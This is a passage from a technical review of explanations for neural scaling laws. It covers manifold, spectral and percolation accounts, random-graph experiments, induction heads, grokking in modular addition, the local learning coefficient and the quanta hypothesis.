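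The evidence is weaker for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension d of 4/0.076, or about 53. In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions when they took the last token from each of 10,000 passages, and about 7 when they took all the tokens from one passage. These dimensions imply exponents of at least 0.044 and 0.57, respectively. Kaplan's exponent is well above the first bound but violates the second. The higher measurement is also unreliable, because their method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates. The exponent to be explained is uncertain too. Kaplan's is low largely because the fit did not include a floor on the loss, and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would require only about 12 dimensions.

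### The spectral account

A second explanation starts from how the data's variance is distributed across directions. The covariance matrix of a dataset records how each pair of input coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order.

Suppose that eigenvalue i is proportional to i^−(1+a), and that a model with N features captures the first N directions and misses the rest. In the simplest case the loss is the missing variance:

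(N+1)^−(1+a) + (N+2)^−(1+a) + … ≈ N^−a / a

The loss exponent is one less than the spectrum's exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives the same exponent for data, because D training examples also determine at most D directions.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found approximate power laws in the spectra of small colour photographs and of embedded Wikipedia text, beginning at about the tenth eigenvalue. Each spectrum has only as many eigenvalues as the input has coordinates (3,072 for the photographs), but models keep improving with far more parameters than that. Passing the photographs through a random linear map did not lengthen the spectrum, but adding a ReLU did. Maloney and colleagues summarise their explanation as "power-law in, power-law out". They also suggest that scaling laws may not require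 a network to learn features, since random features suffice in their model. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyses mathematically how a power-law spectrum passes through such random maps.

Training an extremely wide neural network, with suitable initial weights, is equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs. The kernel is the function that measures similarity, and it has its own spectrum of eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues show that the exponent depends on both the task and the kernel. If the target function's power in component i falls as i^−(1+a) and the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^−q, the error with regularisation falls with exponent a/q or 2, whichever is smaller. The limit is 2 because the error in any single component eventually falls with that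 exponent. Their theory matched the error of a trained network on images of handwritten digits.

The manifold and spectral accounts overlap. On a d-dimensional manifold, the i-th eigenvalue of a kernel with t continuous derivatives must fall at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d). Bahri and colleagues expect typical kernels to reach this limit, which gives a loss exponent of t/d. So a low-dimensional manifold is one possible source of a power-law spectrum, but the exponent alone is not enough to identify it as the actual source.

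Knowing the spectrum may not be enough either, because a network need not learn the largest components first. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) considers components whose contributions to the loss fall as j^−1.6, where j is the component's rank. Learning them in order gives an exponent of 0.6. Wang proves that if a network has learned N components but the first one it missed has a rank of about N^0.25, the same spectrum can give any exponent from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which components the network has learned beyond that gap.

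### Which exponents carry information

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scaling, both of which can occur when either data or model size increases. In resolution-limited scaling, the resource being increased is the bottleneck and the other is effectively unlimited. The exponent is usually between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. In variance-limited scaling, the other resource is the bottleneck, so the loss approaches a plateau above its true minimum. The gap between the loss and this plateau shrinks in inverse proportion to dataset size or, for deep networks, to width.

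The variance-limited exponent of 1 follows from little more than smoothness. If the loss has a well-behaved limit as the dataset size D grows, it can be expanded in powers of 1/D, and the first correction is proportional to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. A variance-limited exponent of 1 therefore provides almost no evidence about mechanism.

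*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that the same model can exhibit both kinds of scaling at once, rather than passing through them as separate phases, as is commonly assumed. In a linear model with a million features and 10,000 examples, adding data reduces the loss with a resolution-limited exponent, while adding features moves the loss toward a plateau with a variance-limited exponent.

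Only the resolution-limited exponent could narrow the list of possible mechanisms, but it has at least three distinct explanations, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is also unclear how such theories apply to language models.

### Brill's percolation model

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, offers a model that includes the manifold account and discrete subtasks as two cases. The model represents possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Each pair of neighbouring points is linked with probability p, and a link means that the same function gives the right answer for both. Linked points form clusters, which physicists study in percolation theory.

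Below a critical value of p, all clusters are finite, and each is a separate subtask. Well above it, one cluster dominates the data, and learning means approximating a single function on a single manifold, as Sharma and Kaplan assume. At the critical value, Brill derives the exponents as follows:

1. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2).
2. The chance that a random point lies in a cluster of size s or larger is then proportional to s^(−1/2).
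3. Rank the clusters from largest to smallest. Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this chance, so its size is proportional to 1/k².
4. A network that has learned the N largest clusters misses a total of about 1/N, which gives a model-size exponent of 1.
5. A sample of D points typically includes only clusters with D/k² above 1, so k reaches about √D. The missing total is about 1/√D, which gives a data exponent of 1/2.

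Each large cluster is also a fractal of dimension 4. Within a cluster, a ReLU network's error falls as N^(−4/4), the same rate as in step 4. The network is therefore on the boundary between being limited by the number of subtasks and being limited by how well it approximates each one.

Step 3 is doubtful because it derives the ranking from a proportion of points instead of a count of clusters. The number of clusters of size s or larger is proportional to s^(−3/2), so the size of the kth largest cluster should fall only as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the missing total to shrink as 1/N. Brill's simulations matched the predicted curves, but they could not reveal this problem because they grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, which favours large clusters and builds in the 1/k² ranking. The learner was also a form of nearest-neighbour regression, not a neural network, and it received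 each point's cluster as an input.

The comparison with language models is loose as well. The predicted data exponent of 0.5 is above both Chinchilla estimates, and Brill takes this as a sign that more efficient scaling remains possible. The predicted model-size exponent is 1 if every parameter counts as a degree of freedom, or 0.387 if only the network's width counts. The second figure is close to the measured 0.34 or 0.35, but the theory does not determine which conversion is right.

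### Power laws from data without power laws

All the derivations above except the manifold one start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They built an Erdős–Rényi random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. A walker moved from node to node, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, and the sequence of visited nodes served as text. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node.

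These sequences contain no power-law correlations. The nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, about 13 on average, and the influence of earlier positions decays exponentially. Yet the loss fell as a power law towards a floor, with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. For model size, the power-law fits had about one-seventh the squared error of exponential fits.

The team repeated the experiment on other graphs and on increasingly realistic language. The simplest language came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. More realistic text came from small transformers trained on web pages.

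| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes, 53,000 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same graph with unequal transition probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with power-law numbers of neighbours, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
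| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Adding a power law to the graph's connections left the data exponent almost unchanged and lowered the parameter exponent modestly. Varying the size of an ordinary random graph had a much larger effect. Across the language experiments, the parameter exponent fell as the text became more structured and its estimated entropy dropped from 5.40 to 3.18 nats per token.

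The transformers' data exponents differ from the variance-limited value of 1. A learner that only counts how often each node follows each other node has that exponent, with an excess loss of about 49,000/D nats on the 8,192-node graph. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is clearly lower, and their exponent of 1.36 on the largest graph is higher. An exponent above 1 is possible because all of a node's neighbours are equally likely, and counting ignores this regularity. Counting also has no parameter exponent to compare with the transformers'.

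The experiments refute the claim that a power law in the loss requires power-law correlations in the data, but not the derivations showing that power-law data are sufficient under certain assumptions. Natural language contains many power laws, such as the frequencies of words, and these may still influence its exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also raise the possibility that a power-law spectrum could develop inside the network, and suggest examining the activations. They think the manifold account doesn't apply because discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. But Sharma and Kaplan look for the manifold in activations, not in raw inputs, so measuring the dimension of these transformers' activations would be a fairer test.

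Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that larger networks may make good solutions easier for training to find. Small networks may be able to represent better solutions than they reach, in which case better training could change the exponent or even remove the power law. Some evidence suggests that training matters. On the same web text, two-layer transformers had a parameter exponent of about 0.35 with standard settings and 0.50 with a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, although context length and batch size also differed. The random-graph results also depended on carefully tuning the learning rate.

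### Observations that could separate the accounts

A relation between two exponents is harder to match by accident than a single exponent. The manifold account and the simplest spectral account predict equal exponents for parameters and data. If a network learns discrete subtasks in order of frequency, and each subtask takes a fixed number of parameters, then a parameter exponent of a implies a data exponent of a/(1+a). For example, Brill's exponents are 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data.

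| Measurements | Parameter exponent, also the data exponent if the two are equal | Data exponent for discrete subtasks | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Educational web pages | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

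The original Chinchilla fit is closer to the prediction for discrete subtasks, while the refit of the same experiments is more consistent with equal exponents. The bigram model is also closer to discrete subtasks, which makes sense because the task is largely memorising a table with very unequal frequencies. The exponents for the random graph and the web pages fall about halfway between the two predictions. The web-page exponents varied by about 0.1 from one model or dataset size to another, so they don't rule out either relation.

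Rescaling whole curves uses more of the data. In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss multiplied by D^b depends only on the ratio N^a/D^b, so the rescaled curves for all dataset sizes should collapse onto one if the exponents and floor are right. The shape of the collapsed curve also shows how the loss approaches its plateau at fixed N. The Chinchilla formula has it approach as D^−b, with b around 0.3, whereas Bahri and colleagues predict 1/D. Kaplan's team had used a different joint formula, which Barkeshli and colleagues note was chosen to allow an expansion in 1/D. For individual Chinchilla model sizes, Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of 0.3 to 0.6, well below 1. Either those models had not reached the variance-limited range, or the argument for 1/D fails when each token is used only once and more data also means more training steps.

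The accounts also differ on where the power law should end. On a manifold, the number of parameters needed to reach a given small loss grows exponentially with the dimension d, and Sharma and Kaplan found roughly this relation in their student networks. In Maloney and colleagues' model, the data come from a finite number of underlying features, and the loss stops following the power law once the parameters or examples outnumber them. If the power law came from learning a finite list of subtasks, it would similarly end once all of them were learned. In ordinary text, such an early plateau would look like a higher irreducible loss. Random walks avoid this ambiguity because their entropy, which sets the irreducible loss, can be calculated exactly.

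The most direct intervention is to change the data in a controlled way. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader groups, which changed the loss but not the data exponent. Adding random noise to images from a related dataset changed the exponent substantially. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Even the manifold account allowed for a different result, because Sharma and Kaplan define the manifold by the task as well as the data. However, the result does not distinguish the manifold explanation from the spectral one, because noise alters both the manifold and the spectrum.

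Wang proposes a stricter experiment with two learning systems and two tasks. Researchers would first measure how quickly each system acquires the directions that matter for each task, then use those measurements to predict the scaling exponents before seeing the loss curves. The most informative prediction would be a reversal, in which one system scales faster on the first task and the other scales faster on the second.

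## Small cases in which a learning curve was traced to a mechanism

For a few learning curves, researchers have found the mechanism behind a regularity and then derived, in simplified settings, why training produces that mechanism. These curves track the loss of one network during training, whereas a scaling law compares many networks. Most of these networks are also very small, or perform a task as simple as adding two numbers.

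### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, every ordinary transformer with more than one layer had a bump in its loss curve, a short period in which the loss fell faster than just before or after. During this period the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The Anthropic team measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there.

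The team attributed the improvement to a circuit of two attention heads. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a key vector for each earlier token and a query vector for the current token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Suppose a text has mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as several tokens ending in "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "urs" for the second time:

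1. In an early layer, one head has copied into every token some information about the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries the information "preceded by urs".
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, matches the current "urs" with that information and makes "leys" more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, and it produces characteristic mistakes. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting "leys" during the bump but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had come after "Mrs".

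The induction-head circuit needs two layers. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a transformer with no attention layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. With one attention layer, it can also learn patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their learning curves had no bump.

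The timing alone is weak evidence because the bump could mark the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. For the largest models, the team also had only about 15 saved copies from all of training, too few to compare the timing precisely.

Two interventions make the case stronger. In the first, the team added an adjustable number to each head that blends every token's key with the key of the token before it, so a single layer can do the work of both steps. One-layer models then had the bump, and two-layer models had it earlier than usual. In the second, the team removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Standard transformers also contain MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, and there the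 effect of removing a head is harder to interpret because heads and neurons interact. The team did not remove heads from its large models, and graded its own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
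| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In small models, the explanation passes the presence and intervention tests. It passes the derivation test only in part, because it predicts that the circuit should lower the loss on repeated text, but not how large the bump will be or when it will begin. Different circuits could also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method, in which the first head copies the position of an earlier occurrence and the second head attends to the position after it.

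### Why induction heads form abruptly

Reddy (2023) built a simplified model of an induction head and traced its sudden appearance to nested operations that the network has to learn in sequence. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that gradient descent can build an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer, but their proof covers only an algorithm that trains the layers in separate stages.

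Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed training in which all the layers learn together. Their network sees a list of items, each followed by a label, and then has to give the label of one item from the list. They prove that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. Three of these became large in their experiments, and each corresponds to one operation:

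- each label attends to the item before it;
- the final item attends to the label that now carries a matching item;
- the output layer reports that label.

When they trained only these three quantities and fixed the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was almost the same but fell slightly sooner. They prove that, in this reduced system, the three always emerge in the same order and the total time grows as the square of the context length. A list twice as long should therefore take about four times as long to learn, a kind of quantitative prediction that Olsson and colleagues could not make.

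The proofs depend on strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, each training step uses the exact average over all possible data, and the items, labels and positions have no preferred directions. The network also stores the output of each attention layer separately instead of adding it to the layer's input. The explanation passes all three tests in this artificial setting, but natural language violates the assumption about the data, and nobody has derived the bump in a real language model this way.

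### Modular addition

A more complete case concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

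By examining the weights, they found that the network treats numbers as angles. The same method works on a clock with only seven positions, 0 to 6, where each step is 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4:

1. Convert the numbers to angles, 257.1 and 205.7 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The total is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 degrees after a full turn.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 102.9 degrees. The score is 1 for the answer 2, which is correct, and lower for every other answer.

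The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It adds angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its attention and MLP layers approximate the products.

One clock is not enough in practice because neighbouring answers score almost as well. With 113 positions, a neighbour of the correct answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several frequencies at once. At frequency 2 every number moves twice as far around the circle, at frequency 3 three times as far, and the network adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 on the seven-position clock, the totals are:

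| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The transformer used five of the 56 frequencies available on a 113-position clock. Of its 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The connections from neurons to outputs had ten significant directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

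Nanda and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the network relies on this algorithm. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing.

They then used the algorithm to define two measures of progress during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the Fourier circuit develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing those five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit. The two measures divide training into three phases:

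| Passes through the training data | Change inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The Fourier circuit gradually forms | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Falls suddenly |

The cause appears to be weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The Fourier circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation to give the same answers, so weight decay favours it. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and without regularisation it never happened. Training on more of the pairs removed the delay between learning the training pairs and answering new ones.

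The loss curve alone would have been misleading here about when the model learned the algorithm. The loss falls suddenly when training removes the memorised answers, which happens thousands of passes after the model has learned the algorithm.

This case passes the presence test as clearly as any in interpretability. It also passes the intervention test, since changing the weight decay or the amount of data changes the curve. But the progress measures use the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can compute them until training ends, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will occur. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) avoids the first problem by measuring the "Fourier fraction", the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on the sum of the two inputs. Computing it requires knowing the task but not the final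 frequencies. But it can rise just because some neurons become stronger, even if the range of features they can express stays the same.

### Why training selects Fourier features

Many sets of weights can add numbers correctly without using a few clean frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training avoids such weights. The margin is the smallest gap, across examples, between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong answer. With very weak regularisation, the network with the lowest training objective has the largest margin for a given total size of weights.

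They prove that in any such network every neuron uses a single frequency, and that every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. In the seven-position clock, using more frequencies increases the margin. If a network divides a fixed total strength equally among its frequencies, the margin is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 0.80 with two frequencies and 1.17 with all three.

The theorem covers addition modulo p in networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their inputs, trained on every possible pair. It describes the best network but does not prove that training reaches it, although trained networks came close in experiments. It explains the single-frequency neurons that Nanda and colleagues found, but their transformer used only five frequencies instead of all 56.

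In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) derive the order in which the frequencies appear. They study two-layer networks that start with very small weights, so that at first no neuron has a noticeable effect on the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards whatever pattern best matches the remaining error. Eventually one becomes large enough to affect the output, grows quickly and removes part of the error, and then the process repeats. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the network learns a new feature at each step.

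One experiment used 20 numbers encoded as shifted copies of a single waveform, made of three frequencies with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients still to be learned, divided by 20, which gives successive levels of 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The trained network learned the strongest frequency first and the weakest last, closely following a numerical simulation of the theory. For the waiting times, the theory gives only a lower bound, which is proportional to one over the cube of the coefficient and therefore eight times as long for a frequency half as strong.

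This result predicts much more of a loss curve than the margin argument does, but it doesn't cover the original grokking experiment. Nanda and colleagues gave each number its own input, which makes all the coefficients equal, so the theory predicts no order. Both theories also assume training on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to fail on and therefore no grokking to explain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes the dynamics in more detail by rewriting the training equations in terms of each neuron's amplitude and phase at every frequency.

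Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the theory from addition to any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The network receives a sequence of operations and must output their combined effect. Irreducible representations, a group's basic components, take the place of frequencies. The team proves that two-layer networks learn these components one at a time, in an order set by how the inputs encode the group. They also prove that simpler components tend to come first, and that this tendency strengthens as sequences get longer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a related theory that includes modular addition and the logical operation XOR as special cases.

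The work on sequences also covers network size. A two-layer network can combine k steps on a clock with n positions if it has about (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × n/2 neurons. With ten positions, that is 30 neurons for two steps and 28,160 for ten. Two-layer networks cannot avoid this exponential growth in general, but a recurrent network handles one step at a time and needs no extra width for longer sequences. The required size therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task. However, Marchetti and colleagues constructed the efficient solutions by hand and have only partial evidence that training finds them.

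### Detecting stages without knowing the circuit

All of these analyses require working out what the circuit does. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside networks during training, also uses measures that don't depend on this. Its main measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

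Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w², these settings form the interval from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so the interval shrinks as ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d parameters has λ = d/2, but neural networks typically have much lower values because many changes to their weights barely affect the loss.

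Singular learning theory uses λ as a measure of complexity. Given n training examples and a loss L, a Bayesian learner favours the region where nL + λ log n is smallest. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.40 and a λ of 40. The learner favours the simple solution up to about 2,300 examples and the more accurate one after that. This switch resembles the sudden transitions in ordinary training but does not explain them, because ordinary training is not Bayesian.

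Researchers can't calculate the volume directly for a large network, so they estimate λ. They start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, with a bias towards low loss and a pull back towards the starting point. They then multiply the average increase in loss by n/log n. Only steep directions raise this average.

In experiments on small transformers, Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimated coefficient, λ, changed course at the points in training when recognisable structures formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this work, calls it the central empirical result of developmental interpretability. The review also notes that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in λ to known events after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance. A change in λ is evidence that something inside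 the network has changed, but it cannot identify the mechanism on its own.

The cause of a learning stage is easier to establish when the model is trained on an artificial language. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses one whose statistics can all be calculated exactly. Early in training, only the first layers are active, and the model uses only the statistics of two or three neighbouring tokens. Later, the middle layers come to represent the deepest hidden structure of the text, and the remaining layers gradually refine the prediction.

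### From one learning curve to a scaling law

Of the two main cases, only the work on modular addition began with a known regularity in the learning curve, since researchers already knew about grokking when they looked for the circuit behind it. The Anthropic team found induction heads in small attention-only models before connecting them with the bump in the loss curve. In both cases, the curve did little to identify the circuit, and researchers found it by examining and altering networks. The circuits then gave theorists something precise to derive. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one small network that performs one task, and theories of such cases may not carry over to large models. Simon and colleagues count solvable settings as evidence that a general theory is emerging, but they expect the theory of realistic networks to break down in many small-scale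 or handcrafted cases.

The mechanism behind a learning curve may also explain little about why models of different sizes perform differently. Olsson and colleagues found that, after the bump, loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer networks to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models had a lower loss overall, but they gained most of that advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, where there is little to copy. A reduction of 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so larger models could still be using better mechanisms. Even so, induction heads explain the bump these models share much better than they explain the gap in loss between them, which is what a scaling law describes.

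Many individual changes also disappear in a loss averaged over all tokens. The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss curve because repeated text is so common, but Olsson and colleagues expect the emergence of arithmetic to have only a microscopic effect on it. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many such transitions. If so, its exponent depends on their sizes and timing, as in the sums of small improvements described earlier.

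Suppose the waveform in their example had a long series of frequencies, each half as strong as the one before. Learning each frequency would cut the remaining loss to a quarter. If the waiting times followed the lower bound, each frequency would take eight times as long to learn as the last, so the loss would fall as training time to the power −2/3. This exponent comes entirely from the list of coefficients, which the experimenters chose, and nobody has a corresponding list for natural language.

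## The quanta hypothesis, which explains smooth scaling by discrete skills

According to the quanta hypothesis, a language model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, the most frequently used first, and a smooth scaling law is the average of many small jumps in performance. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark of MIT proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. It is the most direct attempt to connect interpretability with scaling laws, because each skill or piece of knowledge is supposed to be a module inside the network, like an induction head. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could in principle list a network's skills, measure how often each one is needed to predict text, and calculate the scaling exponent from those frequencies.

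### Three assumptions and a power law

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module that, for example, retrieves a fact or implements an algorithm. They make three assumptions:

1. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds quanta from further down the same list.
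3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. Quantum k helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(a+1).

Suppose also that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has higher loss on tokens that depend on the others. Its reducible loss is therefore proportional to the sum of the remaining quanta's frequencies, which scales as n^−a, like the missing variance in the spectral account. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is a.

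For data, suppose a network learns a quantum only after seeing some minimum number of examples that use it. Quantum n appears about D × n^−(a+1) times in D examples, so the last quantum to reach the minimum has n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). The data exponent is therefore a/(a+1). Training steps have the same exponent if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

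With a = 0.34, predicting text requires the thousandth quantum about 10,000 times less often than the first. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many quanta and so 7.7 times as many parameters. Halving the loss also takes 7.7^1.34, or about 15, times as much data, because the additional quanta are rare. The original Chinchilla fit implies 12 times as much data, and the refit implies 6.5 times.

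The loss stays close to a power law under some changes to the assumptions. For example, if a network without the right quantum can only guess from overall frequencies, rarer quanta reduce the loss more per use, and the formula gains a term proportional to n^−a log n. But the third assumption already contains a power law in how often quanta are needed, so the explanation depends on whether real text has these frequencies.

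### A task built from 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, a task designed to satisfy it. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 bits indicate which of 500 subtasks to perform, and the other 100 are the data. Each subtask is to decide whether three particular data bits contain an odd number of ones, and the network has to learn which three. The frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^−1.4, so a is 0.4.

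In networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped fairly suddenly. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched less well. The theory predicts 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. One cause was that learning time grew as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. That alone would raise the prediction only to 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4) = 0.35. The finite list of subtasks probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, because the loss falls towards zero as the network runs out of subtasks to learn. Once it has learned 50 of the 500, the log-log slope of the loss against the number learned is about 0.66 instead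 of 0.4.

The data exponent was also too high when a was small. The team had stopped each of these runs at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with data roughly as predicted. The parameter exponent was below a for small values of a and above it for large ones. The mechanism is built into this artificial task, and the curve responds to changes in the frequencies, but the formula predicts the exponents only roughly.

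### What individual tokens show

For language, the team measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest fell as N^−0.083, where N is the number of parameters. The team left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend. Given a parameter exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts that loss falls during training with an exponent of 0.077, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06. Language models therefore improved more slowly than predicted, while the networks in the parity task improved faster. None of these fits included a floor on the loss.

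In the parity task, the loss on a subtask is usually either high or close to zero, but the Pythia losses did not divide into two such groups. Losses near zero were the most common, and increasingly so in larger models, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave probabilities between 1/32 and 1/1,024, contributed most of the average loss.

The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The team borrowed terms from genetics and called a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic, although the derivation of the scaling law assumes they are all monogenic.

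### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for quanta inside a network. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the two gradients should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions.

They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model:

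1. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those it could have copied from a repeated phrase.
2. They calculated the gradient for each token and the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, grouped tokens whose gradients had small angles between them. They set the number of groups, for example to 400.

Many of the groups made sense. In one, the tokens differed, but the model predicted them all by the same rule, continuing a numbered list. Most groups contained occurrences of a single token, usually predicted for the same reason. In a model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day".

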